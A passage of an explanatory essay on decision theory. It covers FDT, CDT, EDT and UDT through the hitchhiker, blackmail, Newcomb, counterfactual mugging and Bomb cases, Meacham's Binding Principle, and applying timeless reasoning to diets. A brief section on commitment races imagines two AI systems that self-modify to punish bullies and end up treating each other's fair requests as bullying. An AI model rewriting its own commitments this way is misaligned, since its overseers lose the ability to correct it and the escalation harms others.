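FDT agents also need enough other FDT agents in the population. When defectors started with a large majority, FDT agents also defected at first, because even a signal that read "FDT" was more likely to be wrong than right. They started cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Random mutation had raised their numbers to that level, and when Topper switched it off, the ratio of defectors to FDT agents stayed at around nine to one. So the run shows that predictable cooperators can take over once there are enough of them, but not that a few can break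 into a hostile population by doing better than everyone else.

Topper's second game is a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and it has the same structure as the hitchhiker. The larger prize is 10,000, the smaller is 1,000, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents took over quickly, even when the population started with only CDT agents. Topper then ran the game six times with random prizes and a random predictor accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT agents quickly dominated in three of the six runs, and the lowest accuracy among them was 68.9%.

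In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will pick the same number as they do, while Topper's CDT agents ignore other CDT agents. With equal numbers of FDT, CDT and random players, FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and CDT agents guess 23.68. The population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper concedes that the CDT players are "perhaps rather shallow", and a causal theorist would surely try to forecast what other causal theorists will do.

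The simulations mostly confirm the algebra. Topper specifies how well agents can read each other, and agents who are good to deal with then do well. A causal theorist needn't dispute that. The prisoner's dilemma also has no impostors, meaning agents that send the FDT signal and then defect. Impostors would do better than honest FDT agents for as long as the signal fooled other agents. Topper's case that real life resembles the simulations rests on everyday observations, such as that poker players study each other's faces and that people tend to distrust someone who fidgets.

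### When the other side has made up its mind

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) describes games in which one player commits to a move and a second player observes it before responding. If the observation is even slightly unreliable, the first player loses all the advantage of committing. Suppose a firm builds a large factory to discourage a rival, who hears about it from a source that is occasionally wrong. If the rival already expects a large factory, it will dismiss a report of a small one as an error. The firm could then save money by building a small factory, so the rival has no good reason to expect a large one.

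Morgan and Várdy (2013) get a similar result in *The Fragility of Commitment* when the follower can observe the leader's action accurately at a small cost. A follower who is sure what the leader has done won't pay to check, and a leader whom nobody checks has no reason to keep the commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are less than fully rational, because a leader who sometimes makes mistakes is worth checking.

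Güth, Ritzberger and Kirchsteiger replied to Bagwell's result by showing that if players may randomise, a noisy game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium close to one of the equilibria of the game without noise. Bhaskar (2005) describes this reply in *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* and shows that it fails in some markets where other people's prices affect what a commitment is worth.

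This differs from the hitchhiker case, where 50.03% accuracy is enough, because that threshold assumes the driver acts on what the traveller's face shows. A driver with firm expectations about travellers might disregard the face. Suppose only one traveller in a hundred pays, and the driver reads faces with 70% accuracy. Of 1,000 travellers, 7 payers and 297 refusers will look honest, so an honest-looking traveller has about a 2% chance of paying. A selfish driver who would need more than $23 to make the trip worthwhile will leave all of them in the desert, including the payers. At 99% accuracy, half of the honest-looking travellers would pay. An honest traveller's rescue therefore depends on the driver's skill and on how other travellers have behaved.

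### Blackmail

A reputation for paying is useful in the desert, but it can attract blackmailers. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that the target will pay.

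CDT and EDT agents pay, because once the letter arrives they can only choose between losing $1,000 and losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer knows they will pay, so she sends them letters. An FDT agent refuses even after receiving the letter, because a decision function that output "pay" would make it a target. Since it refuses, the blackmailer has nothing to gain by threatening it and a great deal to lose.

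She will sometimes be wrong, and then the refuser loses $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she wrongly expects payment from a refuser 0.09% of the time. A refuser then loses $900 on average, and a payer, whom she always blackmails, loses $1,000. Refusing is slightly better. It stops being better when the error rate passes 0.1%. (The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% a refuser loses only $110 on average.)

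At these stakes, refusing the blackmailer requires a far better predictor to be worthwhile than paying the driver does. The damage is a thousand times the demand, so refusing has to make threats a thousand times rarer. If the blackmailer asked for $500,000, refusing would only have to make threats a little more than twice as rare. Repeated demands also make refusing easier to justify, since a payer who expects one every month faces a much larger total bill.

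EDT agents are open to a stranger kind of extortion. In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor explains in the letter that they send it only if the house is sound and the homeowner will pay, or if the house has termites and the homeowner won't. An EDT agent pays because paying would prove that there are no termites, even though it has no effect on whether there are any. CDT and FDT agents refuse. Anyone who can predict an EDT agent this well can collect $1,000 from it whenever its house is sound.

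### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins a dollar from the other if the coins match and loses a dollar if they differ. An opponent who can guess a player's choice 70% of the time wins 40 cents a round on average. Honesty and a firm character don't help the player, whose only defence is to be hard to guess.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a game of this kind in a footnote. Someone has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The FDT agent always loses, while agents that follow other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the game unfair to FDT because it singles out one way of deciding, and they suggest comparing it with a game in which CDT agents have to choose differently from a copy of a CDT agent. That's reasonable when comparing theories, but an agent can still lose by being predictable,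 as a tennis player can when her opponent has learned where she serves.

Randomising can help an agent that others can predict. Suppose a man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. Death has already predicted whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting there. Fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000, and survival is worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent stays in Damascus, since it will die either way and staying saves $1,000. But if someone offers it a truly random coin for $1, it should buy the coin and toss it to choose a city, because Death can't foresee the toss and the agent gets an even chance of living. A computer's pseudorandom numbers wouldn't help, because they follow from a fixed rule that Death can work out.

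Anyone who understands the reasoning of the agent that tosses the coin can predict that it will toss, but not where it will go. A player of matching pennies can likewise announce a policy of tossing a fair coin every round without giving the opponent an advantage.

### The race to commit first

If an agent benefits when others can predict that it won't back down, each side may want to commit before the other. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve or crash. If both drivers do this at the same moment, they crash.

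Kokotajlo argues that agents who choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how a situation came about, are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who is likely to yield, and they yield to credible threats unless they fear for their reputation. Each of two such agents therefore wants to commit before learning what the other has committed to, even though both would be better off if they thought for longer before committing. An agent can commit first in this sense even if it commits later by the clock, as long as it hasn't yet learned of the other's commitment.

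A policy of never giving in to bullies may not be safe, because people disagree about what bullying is. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies severely. Each treats a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they use different formulas to calculate fair shares. When they meet years later, each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying.

An agent with an updateless theory follows the policy that looked best before it made any observations. Kokotajlo sees adopting such a theory as a way of making many commitments at once. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless on first hearing of the idea, and was later glad that the resolution hadn't been binding. A friend of Kokotajlo's, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was lucky that she couldn't commit to that either.

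*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that an agent could escape this pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might stop a small conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

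### What to be predictable about

Being predictable helps an agent when the other side's best response to an accurate forecast is one the agent wants. A driver who foresees payment wants to give the ride, and a blackmailer who foresees refusal wants to find someone else. In matching pennies, being predictable hurts the player, because an opponent who foresees her move can take her money. The same agent can want to be predictable about some things and unpredictable about others. A poker player wants everyone at the table to be sure that she will pay her debts but unable to tell whether she is bluffing.

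Promising to pay the driver is also less risky than refusing to pay a blackmailer. If the driver wrongly doubts the promise, the agent is no worse off than if it had never intended to pay. An agent that refuses blackmail loses a thousand times the demand if the blackmailer wrongly expects it to give in. An agent whose intentions are hard to read should therefore be slower to adopt a policy of refusing, at least when the demand is small and unlikely to be repeated.

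A person's earlier self can also play the driver's role by predicting what the person will do later. A worker on a coffee break who expects to give in and keep watching won't start the first episode, just as the driver won't pick up someone he expects to refuse to pay. But the traveller values money and survival the same throughout the trip, while the worker's preferences change after the first episode.

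## When the later self knows more than the earlier one did

At the cash machine, the traveller knows that the driver gave them the ride, which they didn't know in the desert. By then, they have already had the full benefit of a policy of paying.

Updating means revising one's probabilities to account for what one has observed. An agent that sees a coin land heads stops giving any weight to tails and bases its choices on the possibilities that remain. This is usually sensible, since someone who sees rain should dress for rain. But it causes trouble when a policy was meant to influence facts that the agent has since observed.

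### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Suppose a person can see into both of Newcomb's boxes before choosing. The first holds $1,000. The second holds $1,000,000 if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected the person to take only that box after seeing the money in it. Otherwise it is empty. The person sees the million. The payoffs are now certain: $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking only the second.

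CDT and EDT agents take both boxes, just as they refuse to pay the driver in town. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate what this costs the agents. The predictor usually foresees their choice and leaves the box empty, so they average $11,000, the same as people who take both boxes when box B is opaque. An agent that had bound itself to leave the $1,000 behind whenever it saw the million could still take the $1,000 if the other box was empty, so it would average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. CDT and EDT agents would both accept such a binding before the prediction.

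The predictor has to forecast what the person would do on seeing a full box, not simply how many boxes they will take. Otherwise, a contrary person could make every forecast wrong by taking both boxes when the million is there and only one when it is missing.

As MacDermott and colleagues point out, an agent can get the $990,010 without binding itself if it acts as it would have liked to bind itself to act. To do this, it has to choose a policy instead of a single act, and judge the policy as though it hadn't yet looked in the boxes. Choosing a policy isn't enough on its own, because an agent that looks first and then picks the best policy given that the million is there will pick the policy of taking both boxes.

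### Counterfactual mugging

An agent that leaves the $1,000 behind at least gets the million, but in counterfactual mugging, an agent that keeps to its policy hands over money and gets nothing. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) gives a version in which a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the agent must decide whether to pay.

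Before the toss, paying looks like a good policy. If the predictor never makes mistakes, a payer can expect 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a refuser can expect nothing. If the predictor is right with probability *p* about payers and refusers alike, paying is better when

5,000*p* − 50 > 5,000(1 − *p*)

which gives *p* > 0.505. After the toss, the $10,000 is out of reach and paying simply costs $100.

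According to the LessWrong article on updateless decision theory, CDT and EDT agents stop being willing to pay at different moments. A CDT agent would commit to paying if it could do so before the predictor examined it, because the commitment would cause a favourable forecast. Once the predictor has scanned it, the CDT agent refuses, even if the coin hasn't landed yet. An EDT agent would still agree at that point, because agreeing is evidence of a favourable forecast, and refuses only after seeing heads. Either agent might pay after all if it suspected it was the predictor's simulation, because its answer could then still earn the $10,000.

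In July 2009, Yudkowsky posted a list of problems that TDT couldn't solve, including a version of this one with larger sums. He thought the agent should obviously pay, because an agent that expected many such offers would rewrite itself to accept them. But he had no general theory that gave this answer. An agent that has seen heads knows it won't get the prize, and he lacked a formal way for it to decide as though it didn't know.

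### Where TDT and UDT part

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that TDT did cover the hitchhiker. The traveller in town and the agent that lost the toss have both seen how things turned out, but only the ride depends on the agent's computation, because the driver forecast the traveller's answer. A TDT agent that imagines refusing therefore also imagines having missed the ride. When the loser of the toss imagines paying, the coin still shows heads and the agent is $100 poorer.

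By this reasoning, a TDT agent that sees the million should take one box, because the million also depends on its output. When the agent imagines an output, it has to accept what follows from it, even if that conflicts with what it sees. If it instead discarded every possibility that conflicted with its observations, it would treat the ride as settled and refuse to pay the driver, but Yudkowsky says TDT pays. In the coin case, the agent refuses to pay either way.

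UDT, which Dai's post introduced, gives a different answer about the coin because a UDT agent still judges policies by the probabilities it had before it observed anything. Dai describes the agent as a program that receives all its memories and sensations as input and must return an output. The agent considers even the worlds that its observations rule out, and looks for everything that depends on its output for this input. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, the agent's answer determines whether it loses $100. If the coin lands tails, the predictor works out what the agent would have answered on heads and uses that to decide whether to give it $10,000. The agent weighs both outcomes by their original probabilities, so it pays the $100 when the coin lands heads.

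| | Sees the million | Hitchhiker, now in town | Has lost the coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Takes both boxes | Refuses | Refuses |
| EDT | Takes both boxes | Refuses | Refuses |
| TDT | Takes one box | Pays | Refuses |
| UDT | Takes one box | Pays | Pays |

UDT agents still use evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent draws balls from an urn that started with five red and five white ones, and scores points for accurate forecasts of the next colour. The best policy is to give red a probability equal to the share of red balls among those left. An agent that follows this policy makes the same forecasts as an updating agent. A UDT agent behaves differently from an updating agent only when something elsewhere depends on how it would respond to what it has seen.

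Dai later revised the theory because an agent following the first version could fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Under the original theory, the agent looks for the best response to the side that came up, so if it expects that it would have taken $10 on the other side, it may take $10 too. Under the revised version, the agent chooses its responses to both sides together and always takes the $20.

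### Whether to update, and what counts as depending on a choice

An argument for ignoring observations can sound like an argument for timeless reasoning about copies and predictors, but MacDermott and colleagues show that these are separate choices. They write the quantities that CDT and FDT maximize as

- CDT: E[*U* | do(*act*), *observations*]
- FDT: E[*U* | do(*policy*)]

where E[*U*] is expected utility. The observations have dropped out of the FDT formula, and a policy has replaced the act. The "do" also means something different. For CDT it covers only physical effects. For FDT it also covers whatever follows logically from the agent's policy, such as what an exact copy does.

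Six decision theories result from combining three views of what depends on an agent's choice (physical effects, logical consequences or any evidence at all) with either updating or not updating on what the agent observes. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see the million, only updating matters. The three theories that update take both boxes, and the three that don't update take only one. When an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its twin, it has observed nothing relevant, so updating makes no difference. The two theories that count only physical effects defect, and the other four cooperate.

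So a causal theorist who stops updating will take one transparent box and still defect against a twin. An agent can also accept that copies share a decision but keep updating on what it sees. MacDermott and colleagues call this combination updateful FDT, and had not seen it in print before. It resembles TDT, but it holds the agent's observations fixed, so it takes both transparent boxes and would not pay the driver.

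FDT requires an agent to work out what would follow if its computation had a different output, and nobody can yet say how it would do this, even in principle. Updateless EDT avoids the problem because an agent that follows it needs only ordinary statistics about how agents with various policies fare. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. But an agent that doesn't update on what it observes will sometimes do what it can see is worse for it, though not updating also keeps a passenger's decision from changing on arrival, which is what a driver wants. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a causal theory that doesn't update, and argues that ignoring observations becomes an advantage when an agent has to give reliable assurances.

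### The Bomb case

William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, devised a case in which keeping to the policy is fatal. An agent has to take one of two open boxes. Taking the Right box costs $100. Taking the Left box is free, but if there is a bomb in it, the agent will burn to death. A predictor who died long ago put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She wrote in a note that she had predicted Right, and the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

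Before the agent knows what is in the box, it can compare the two policies. An agent that would take Right on finding a bomb almost always loses $100. An agent that would take Left almost always finds the box empty and loses nothing, but has one chance in 10²⁴ of burning to death. If avoiding that death is worth *V* dollars, the policy of taking Left has an expected cost of *V*/10²⁴ dollars, which is a trillionth of a dollar for someone who values their life at a trillion dollars. Taking Left is the better policy unless *V* is more than about 10²⁶.

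Now the agent sees the bomb. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left would kill it. CDT and EDT agents take Right, while FDT and UDT agents take Left. If a TDT agent pays the driver for the reason given above, it should take Left too, because the bomb's presence depends on its output just as the ride did.

MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff. He anticipates the reply that nobody is ever completely certain of a fact about the world, and says that a version of the principle for near-certainty would work just as well.

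A commenter under MacAskill's post noticed that it doesn't say whether the agent in the predictor's simulation saw a bomb. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, the real agent can plan to take Left when the box is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. Finding a bomb then shows that the predictor made a mistake, and even a UDT agent pays the $100. The theories conflict only if the predictor predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb.

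The conflict also depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. For someone who values their life at $10 million, taking Left is the better policy only if she errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. If she were wrong once in a thousand, that policy would cost $10,000 on average, and a UDT agent would take Right. No human forecaster comes anywhere near the accuracy that would make Left worthwhile, so people who adopt UDT are unlikely to have to take it, and the case serves as a test of whether the principle is right.

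### Judging the policy or the act

Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, replied that taking Left is best given the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill gives an error rate, so other outcomes were possible. Demski holds that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a way to predictably get agents into it, and should judge agents by how they do across everything that could happen. By that standard, agents that take Left do better.

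Other defenders compare the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who accepted wonderful odds, lost, and now complains that the bet was irrational. But the gambler has already lost the money, while the agent can still avoid the bomb by taking Right. A defender can answer that a good predictor won't offer favourable terms to someone who will back out after losing. That is a reason to want to be an agent who wouldn't back out, but the agent, who is the last person in the universe and can see the bomb, can accept that reason and still ask why they should take Left.

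MacAskill doubts that earlier probabilities are a good standard. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tried both and prefers hummus. He says that, judged by their earlier beliefs, they should choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by those beliefs was to eat whichever sandwich they turned out to like, so a UDT agent chooses hummus. This answers the sandwich objection but doesn't help with Bomb, where the best policy and the best act differ.

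A later defence, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), argues that one-boxing must be the answer to Newcomb's problem if the agent and predictor subjunctively depend on the same function. This argument has trouble with Bomb, where an agent about to take Left can see that the predictor reached the opposite answer, so the two didn't match on this occasion. Demski's defence avoids this difficulty because it includes the losses from the rare mismatches when evaluating the policy.

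The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, distinguishes the question of which agent to build from the question of what it is rational to do now. His *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) considers someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. He thinks they should obviously pay. They probably wouldn't have been blackmailed if they were the type to refuse, but he considers this irrelevant because they are being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

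Schwarz grants that an engineer might do well to build agents that refuse blackmail, depending on who else is around. If someone punished FDT agents, for example, it would be unwise to build one. But the engineer could also change what the agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer ruining both itself and the blackmailer to giving in will refuse by ordinary causal reasoning. Its later self keeps to the policy because it wants to, and doesn't have to disregard anything it knows.

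Schwarz also describes a person deciding whether to have children, who is sure that doing so would make them miserable. They believe their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, they would probably never have existed. They would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT tells them to have a child. An agent that updated would take its existence as given. FDT's followers end up with much worse lives here than causal theorists do, and the policy harms a later person who already has the benefit of existing.

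MacAskill suggests applying causal decision theory to characters and habits as well as to acts. A causal theorist can have excellent reasons to become someone who keeps promises, even if keeping some of those promises is irrational.

### Meacham and the Binding Principle

If CDT and EDT agents would do well whenever they could bind themselves, perhaps they lose because they lack that ability, not because their theory is bad. Meacham examines this defence in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2009), drawing it from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Their main example is Satan's apple. Satan offers Eve half an apple, then a quarter, then an eighth and so on, speeding up so that he makes infinitely many offers in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses Eden, which is worth 10 to her.

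One more piece can never turn a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever else Eve does, she gains by accepting the piece in front of her. She accepts them all and ends up with 1 − 10, or −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would keep Eden and nearly the whole apple. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that Eve is rational and merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham turns their defence into the Binding Principle, which holds that counterintuitive results don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves.

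Meacham rejects the principle. An Eve who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. To say that she would then be all right is to say that she would be all right in some other situation. It would be a fair excuse if no rule could save her without binding, but some rules can. Meacham's example is to choose the strategy *CS* with the highest value of

Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *iu*(*w*)

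and then do what it prescribes. Here *ic* is how likely each possible world *w* would be under the strategy, by the agent's initial beliefs, and *iu* is how much the agent initially valued that world. An agent that follows this rule acts as it would have bound itself to act, without needing willpower or an earlier promise. A strategy covers what to do after learning various things, so the agent's later knowledge still affects what it does, much as in UDT.

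In a variant of the rule, the agent judges strategies by its current values, rather than its initial ones, and its best estimate of its initial beliefs. A later self following this variant would set aside what it had learned but keep any new values. The two versions agree about the traveller, whose values don't change, but could disagree about a worker who now wants a second episode.

Meacham finds such rules more attractive than before but doesn't fully endorse them. One of his doubts concerns an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. A sophisticated chooser would stay at home. Applying the rule means assuming she will follow the best plan, and she has good reason to think she won't.

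### The great commitment

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes keeping what FDT recommends but dropping the claim that it is rational. It starts from a point nearly everyone accepts, that it would be good to commit in advance to refusing a blackmailer who can predict one's response. There are too many situations like this to foresee them all, so Schmied argues that a person should commit now, once, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Schmied calls this the "great commitment". At the cash machine, someone who has made it thinks that paying is a waste of money, but pays out of something like loyalty to a past self.

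Schmied tests the idea on a rewritten version of Bomb. The predictor forecasts what the agent will do on seeing the bomb, which removes the ambiguity, and taking Right means spending hours cleaning up glitter. In the story, the agent panics and reaches for the harmless box, but can't bring themselves to betray their past self and takes Left. Schmied says that whether a real person could do this is an empirical question. He thinks such commitments are possible because telling yourself to get up early can be enough to make you do it. This is modest support, since plenty of people who tell themselves this stay in bed, even though getting up is only mildly unpleasant.

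A reader objected that the commitment would make people ignore only what they learned after making it. Someone who still reasons causally, like the CDT agent that rewrote itself on Tuesday, has no reason to commit themselves about forecasts that already exist. In Bomb, the forecast already exists, since the predictor is long dead. Schmied answers that hardly anyone has had their choices forecast closely enough for this to matter. That is true of people, but the agent in Bomb has been forecast that closely.

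The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that CDT and FDT are both right, CDT about which act is rational and FDT about which way of deciding is rational. Newcomb's problem, he thought, shows that a rational way of deciding can produce an irrational act. Schmied prefers to say that FDT is correct. He thinks the new framing fails because anyone trying to justify taking Left will run into the same questions about changing the past and about worlds that don't exist.

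### Complying because one agrees

Someone who has made the great commitment can think that paying is irrational and pay anyway. In an online exchange, a sceptic asked why a future self would honour a commitment to UDT when following it was no longer best from that self's point of view. A person sympathetic to UDT, who had stopped fully endorsing it, replied that if their later self followed something like UDT, it would do so because it thought this was the right thing to do, not because of a commitment.

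The sympathiser also thought it would be strange to want to overrule a later self who cares about the same things and knows more about which world is real. The sceptic saw nothing strange in it, since the traveller's incentives change on the way into town even though their values don't. The sceptic cared only about the real world and saw no separate reason to be consistent over time.

If the sceptic is right, understanding UDT perfectly wouldn't be enough to make a traveller pay. The traveller would also have to care what would have happened if the driver had left them in the desert, or believe for some other reason that the earlier plan still counts. A driver who can see that belief in the traveller's face still has to judge whether it will last until the traveller reaches the cash machine.

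## Treating today's choice as the choice on every similar day

Mowshowitz's change of diet began on a walk home from class. He regularly stopped at a pizza place for garlic knots, which he liked a lot, but he also hated being fat. On the way there one day, he realized that he wouldn't be so fat if he didn't buy the knots every day. He asked himself whether he would give up that day's knots if he could enjoy, that same day, the full effect of never having had any. He didn't know how big the effect would be, but he clearly preferred it to the knots. He walked past and never went in for a snack again.

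Most people outside a pizza place compare a snack now with being slimmer at some later date. Mowshowitz compared two versions of the same day, one in which he was heavier and ate knots and one in which he was lighter and didn't. This tilts the comparison slightly towards abstaining, because he had to go without knots for a while before he felt any benefit. For a habit that might otherwise last decades, that delay probably doesn't matter much.

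He then made rules for the rest of his diet. He decided how much of each meal was worth eating and forbade himself any more. He went from three meals a day to two and gave up all snacks, which cut what he ate by more than a third, and within a few weeks he no longer got hungry at night. He also weighed himself every day against a baseline. If he was below it, he lowered the baseline and let himself cheat a little. If he was too far above it, he cut out every meal that had more calories than his average. When he felt tempted, he reminded himself that he would make the same decision next time, so he was deciding what he would always do.

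It's hard to say how much TDT had to do with this. Mowshowitz changed several things at once, and most people who gave up a third of their food would lose weight whatever they thought about decision theory. He also did it before he was introduced to TDT, and only realised years later that he had, in effect, been using it. He says that diets like his almost never work, and lists five things in his favour: "extraordinarily strong willpower", a liking for rules, complete belief in what he was doing, a life in which he could put up with some hunger, and the habit of thinking of every change as permanent. Even so, his earlier attempts at precommitment had repeatedly failed. One reader had started flossing every night by assuming that tonight's choice would probably be every night's choice, while another had thought along similar lines and was still weak-willed.

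### The other agent

TDT is most useful when an agent deals with copies of itself or with good predictors, and critics of using it in everyday life ask where people would find either. Mowshowitz answers that a person always has a link to themselves: "You can be that other agent". Someone who passes the same shop at the same hour with the same appetite as yesterday is about as close to a copy of yesterday's self as anyone is likely to meet.

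In a TDT diagram, the node for the output of the customer's computation has an arrow to each afternoon's choice. When the customer imagines setting that node to "walk past", the choice changes on every afternoon, so today's customer doesn't have to control tomorrow's. In a comment on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's essay *Can you control the past?* (2021), Vladimir Nesov suggests thinking of the agent as an algorithm that acts through its instances, rather than as one instance controlling the others. On that view, the same algorithm acts through both Monday's customer and Tuesday's.

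### A year of doughnuts

The reader with the doughnut habit had a pile of them to walk past in the office cafeteria every morning. This reader's method was to assume that they would always make the same choice in similar circumstances, work out the one or two most important consequences, and decide as though those consequences would arrive immediately. A doughnut has about 180 calories, and the reader worked five days a week for 50 weeks of the year. Counting 3,500 calories to a pound of body weight, a doughnut every working day comes to

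180 × 5 × 50 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 13 pounds a year

At 75 cents each, the doughnuts would also cost about $190. The reader didn't want to pay $190 and immediately gain 13 pounds for the pleasure of eating them, and would probably have paid $190 to lose 13 pounds.

One doughnut adds less than an ounce by this rule, which nobody would notice. Multiplying by 250 attaches a whole year's consequences to a single decision. A fair comparison must also include a year's pleasure, so it weighs 13 pounds against 250 doughnuts, not one. But multiplying both sides by 250 can't change which is larger. If a doughnut is worth more to someone than 75 cents and a fraction of an ounce, then 250 doughnuts should be worth more than $190 and 13 pounds.

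The sum can change a reader's mind partly because they imagine gaining all the weight today, when they would normally care less about it because it is far off. The harm may also grow faster than the number of doughnuts, since an ounce is invisible but 13 pounds may mean buying new trousers.

The calorie rule is crude because it assumes that a daily surplus keeps adding weight at the same rate. A heavier body uses more energy, so the same surplus adds less and less weight over time. People also adjust what they eat at other meals. The reader tended to eat another 200 to 300 calories on doughnut days, which by the same arithmetic would make the gain 27 to 34 pounds a year. Straight-line projections are also unreliable for weight loss. In *Why You Can't Resist the Office Doughnuts*, the journalist Tamar Haspel (2016) notes that at the commonly recommended rate of a pound a week, she should have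 lost 780 pounds in the 15 years she spent trying, but she lost 25.

An error of this size didn't matter much to the reader, who wanted to be ten pounds lighter in a year and would have been unhappy to gain even five. It would matter to someone who found the choice close.

The reader also found it harder to act on the answer than to reach it. At first, the reader would decide against a doughnut, then get up, walk to the cafeteria and buy one anyway, with "almost an alien hand sense". The reader overcame this by stopping, sometimes with eyes closed, and refusing to do anything that didn't fit the decision. Initially the reader had to repeat the reasoning several times a day, but later went whole days without thinking about doughnuts.

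### What connects one day to the next

The sum assumes that all 250 mornings go the same way. Whether that's a fair assumption depends on what connects this morning's choice to the others.

Consider again the worker who has finished one episode on a coffee break and now wants a second. Suppose that watching it is worth 10 points more to the worker, right now, than going back to work. The worker also expects 200 more breaks this year and would like to stop after one episode at each of them. From where the worker now sits, each later break at which they stop is worth 1 point. Let *d* be the difference that stopping today makes to the chance of stopping at a later break. Stopping today is the better choice if

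200*d* > 10

or in other words if *d* is more than 5 percentage points.

Under CDT, only the effects of stopping today count towards *d*, while under EDT, whatever stopping is a sign of also counts.

**Habit and precedent.** Today's choice may simply cause similar choices later. Pollock (2012), in *Why New Year's Resolutions Have No Teeth*, imagines someone who planned to work out one evening but is tired and hungry. They decide to run further tomorrow instead, then put it off again the next evening. Pollock points out that acting a certain way once strengthens a general disposition to act that way. Similarly, the doughnut reader noticed that eating doughnuts on some mornings set off cravings that lasted until they were eating one every morning.

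CDT, EDT and TDT all count effects like these. Pollock says that skipping the workout was no mistake under CDT, but that's true only if the effect on later evenings is too small to outweigh the pleasure of staying in. A causal theorist who expects skipping one workout to lead to skipping fifty more should exercise.

A choice can also causally affect later ones by setting a precedent. A worker who remembers giving in yesterday may expect to give in tomorrow, and so see less point in holding out today. The psychiatrist George Ainslie bases a theory of willpower on such expectations in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (2012).

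Giving in today can also make resisting tomorrow more likely. One of Mowshowitz's readers observed that people sometimes skip junk food because they have been eating it all week. For someone like that, *d* could even be negative.

Today's choice may instead be a sign of a trait that it can't change, as choosing chocolate in Newcomb's Soda was a sign of which soda a volunteer had drunk. The online post *Chocolate ice cream after all* quotes a similar case from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper, in which people with a certain gene tend to get throat abscesses and to chew gum. Chewing gum leaves a person better off whether or not they have the gene.

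Now suppose a gene for restlessness makes people watch second episodes throughout their working lives. Stopping today is then evidence of a better year ahead but doesn't cause one. Under CDT and TDT, the worker should watch the episode. Under EDT, the worker should stop if the evidence is strong enough, unless the worker already knows whether they have the gene and learns nothing more from the choice.

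**The same reasoning.** Finally, the worker may reason through the same question at every break and reach the same answer. Pollock claims that someone who skips a workout strengthens a disposition and also implicitly decides to skip whenever they are at least as disinclined to exercise. Pollock calls the second claim "more controversial", and it does need a separate argument, because a single evening can add to a disposition without settling what happens on all the others. To accept the claim, someone has to think that they will repeat the reasoning on the other evenings, not just that habits are strong.

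If the later evenings repeat the same computation, TDT counts them as part of what the person is deciding. EDT counts them too, since today's answer is excellent evidence of the later ones. CDT leaves them out, because one run of a computation doesn't cause another.

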